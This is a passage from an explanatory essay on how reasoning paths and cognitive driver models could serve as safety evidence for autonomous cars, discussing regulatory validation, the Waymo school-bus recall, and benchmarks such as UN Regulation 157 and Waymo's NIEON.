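Most updates probably change a policy very little, so most of the old evidence still counts, but somebody has to show what changed. A developer can run recorded scenes through the old and new versions of any policy and compare the actions. With a readable policy, she can also find scenes where the action stayed the same but the reason changed, such as when the new version responds to the walk signal instead of the pedestrian.

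Good outcomes can also hide a fault. A tester who counted collisions in the cyclist tests of Motional's car would have found none, because the backup system stopped the car when the planner did not.

Crash statistics should therefore be the main evidence in common situations, and reasoning paths can help where there is little crash data. The UN rules leave room for this limited role because they ask for several kinds of evidence, including what GlobalAutoRegs' summary calls "multi-pillar validation", which consists of virtual, track and real-world tests.

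### Different uses, different standards of proof

A reasoning path doesn't need to satisfy all four premises to be useful. The table shows which ones matter for each use.

| Use | The path produced the action | Reviewers recognize unsound paths | Tests represent service | Sound paths lead to safe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in development | Helpful | Yes | No | No |
| Monitoring in service | Helpful | Partly | No | No |
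| Investigating a crash | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Supporting approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reasoning paths are easiest to rely on during development, because if a path points to the wrong cause, an engineer loses some time and finds out when the fix doesn't work. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) argues that explanations can contribute to safety analysis as well as to public trust, but says that little research has examined this.

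For cars in service, developers and regulators use *safety performance indicators*, which can give warning before a crash. The European Commission tested several on human driving data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, which means that a randomly chosen crash looked riskier than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Crashes are so rare that an indicator this good would still raise mostly false alarms if used to predict individual crashes, but a rising average across a fleet could be informative.

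Reasoning paths could supply further indicators, such as how often no rule matches, a safety filter overrides the policy, or the car follows a reasoning path that never appeared in testing. A sudden increase in any of these after an update would be a good reason to look closer. The indicators would need the same kind of test against crashes and near-crashes before anyone relied on them.

Crash investigators need the recorded path to be the true cause of the car's behaviour, even if it represents nothing beyond that crash. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) lists accident investigation among the reasons for making cars explain their decisions.

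An approval authority has the hardest task because it has to judge decisions the car hasn't made yet. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose letting an inspector ask about such decisions directly. Their example is a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. A program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans makes the rover's main decisions. When the inspector asks why the rover can't go to a certain point, the program tries out the instruction to go there without moving the rover. It then reports the obstacle, such as the point being closer to a waste drum than the rules allow.

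For the right turn, an inspector could ask why the car can't proceed with a person 3 m from its path. If no rule stops the car, she has found a fault without endangering anyone. Luckcuck and colleagues had designed this system but not yet built it. The system also needs all the rover's information to pass through, or at least be copied to, the program that makes the decisions. If a car's brake controller has its own camera, the answer could be incomplete.

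### Waymo and the school buses

A recent investigation helps show what reasoning paths could add in practice. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, someone filmed a driverless Waymo in Atlanta going around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses that school year, five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software. In December, Waymo issued a software recall for more than 3,000 cars.

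Several faults could produce the same behaviour:

- The car doesn't recognize the vehicle as a school bus.
- It recognizes the bus but can't see the lights or stop arm, and treats them as off.
- It sees the signals but treats the stop arm like an ordinary stop sign, so it stops briefly and then goes.
- It has the right rule, but a rule for going around stopped vehicles wins.

These faults need different repairs. More training images might help with the first but would not help with the last. All four would look much the same in a video taken from the pavement, but a faithful reasoning path would distinguish them.

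In the Atlanta case, Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that its lights and stop sign weren't visible from the car's position. A reasoning path for the car's decision might run from "stopped bus, no active signals seen" to "go around". A reviewer could then see that the rule was at fault as well as the car's limited view, since a driver who can't see a school bus's signals shouldn't assume that they are off. Engineers could also search the logs for every other time this rule fired near a bus, including when no children were present. Such a search might have exposed more of the problem before the first update.

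A reasoning path would be less useful if the mistake came from outside the policy. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for information in confusing situations. If a staff member wrongly answered that a bus's signals were off, the car could reason soundly from that answer and still pass the bus illegally. The record would have to include the question and the answer.

Waymo's engineers have internal data that outsiders don't, and may have found the causes without a reasoning path. Reasoning paths would probably help NHTSA and the school district more, since they otherwise depend heavily on Waymo's account. Existing records might not help them much, because the UN data requirements concentrate on events such as collisions, and a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone might not trigger a detailed recording. Such a case wouldn't appear in injury statistics either, although it is clearly relevant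 to safety.

### Cognitive models as benchmarks

A cognitive model can contribute to a safety case even when the car's own policy is opaque. A model of a good human driver can provide the standard for how well the car should have driven in a given situation.

The draft guidance for the UN rules, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, uses a "competent and careful human driver" as the general comparison. Manufacturers must explain how they apply this comparison. They may use a reference driver or specify good behaviour directly, and the guidance doesn't rank either approach above the other.

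An older UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, includes a simple reference driver model for highways. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, 0.75 seconds to react and another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking at 0.774 g. In the right turn at 20 km/h, this driver would travel 6.4 m before starting to brake and need about 10 m in total to stop, and so would hit a pedestrian who stepped out 8 m ahead. An automated car with the same brakes that started braking after 0.3 seconds would stop in 5.3 m.

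Waymo's benchmark, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), is more psychological. It represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström et al., 2024) describes how it determines response times. A driver has expectations about other road users, for instance that a car waiting at a side road will stay there. When the car begins to pull out, evidence against this expectation builds up until the driver responds. The more slowly the evidence builds up, the later the response. The model resembles evidence-accumulation models of gap acceptance, but it determines when an evasive manoeuvre should begin.

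Scanlon and colleagues (2022) used NIEON to assess Waymo's software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona. They put both NIEON and the software in the role of the road user who had to respond to another's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The difference is only one crash in eight from a small set, so it isn't convincing evidence that the software is better than an attentive human. But matching NIEON is a demanding standard, because no real driver watches every conflict all the time. The human crash rates in Waymo's road statistics, by contrast, include drunk and distracted drivers.

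The choice of human model therefore affects the conclusion. A model trained to copy the drivers in NL2CA's highway scene would be a poor benchmark because those drivers failed nearly half their trials. A study of human-likeness needs to model people's actual driving, but a safety case needs a model of how an attentive person can drive. A developer who uses the same cognitive model as both policy and benchmark would also learn little from comparing them, because the car would match the benchmark even where both were wrong.

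Benchmarks that focus on reactions leave out the driving that prevents an emergency. In the right-turn example, the reference driver couldn't stop for a pedestrian who stepped out 8 m ahead, so a reviewer might classify the crash as unavoidable. But a careful driver who saw someone waiting at the kerb would have approached at 10 km/h instead of 20 and, with the same reaction time and braking, stopped in about 4.4 m. To credit a car for slowing early, or fault it for failing to, the benchmark has to include what a driver expects before anyone steps into the road.
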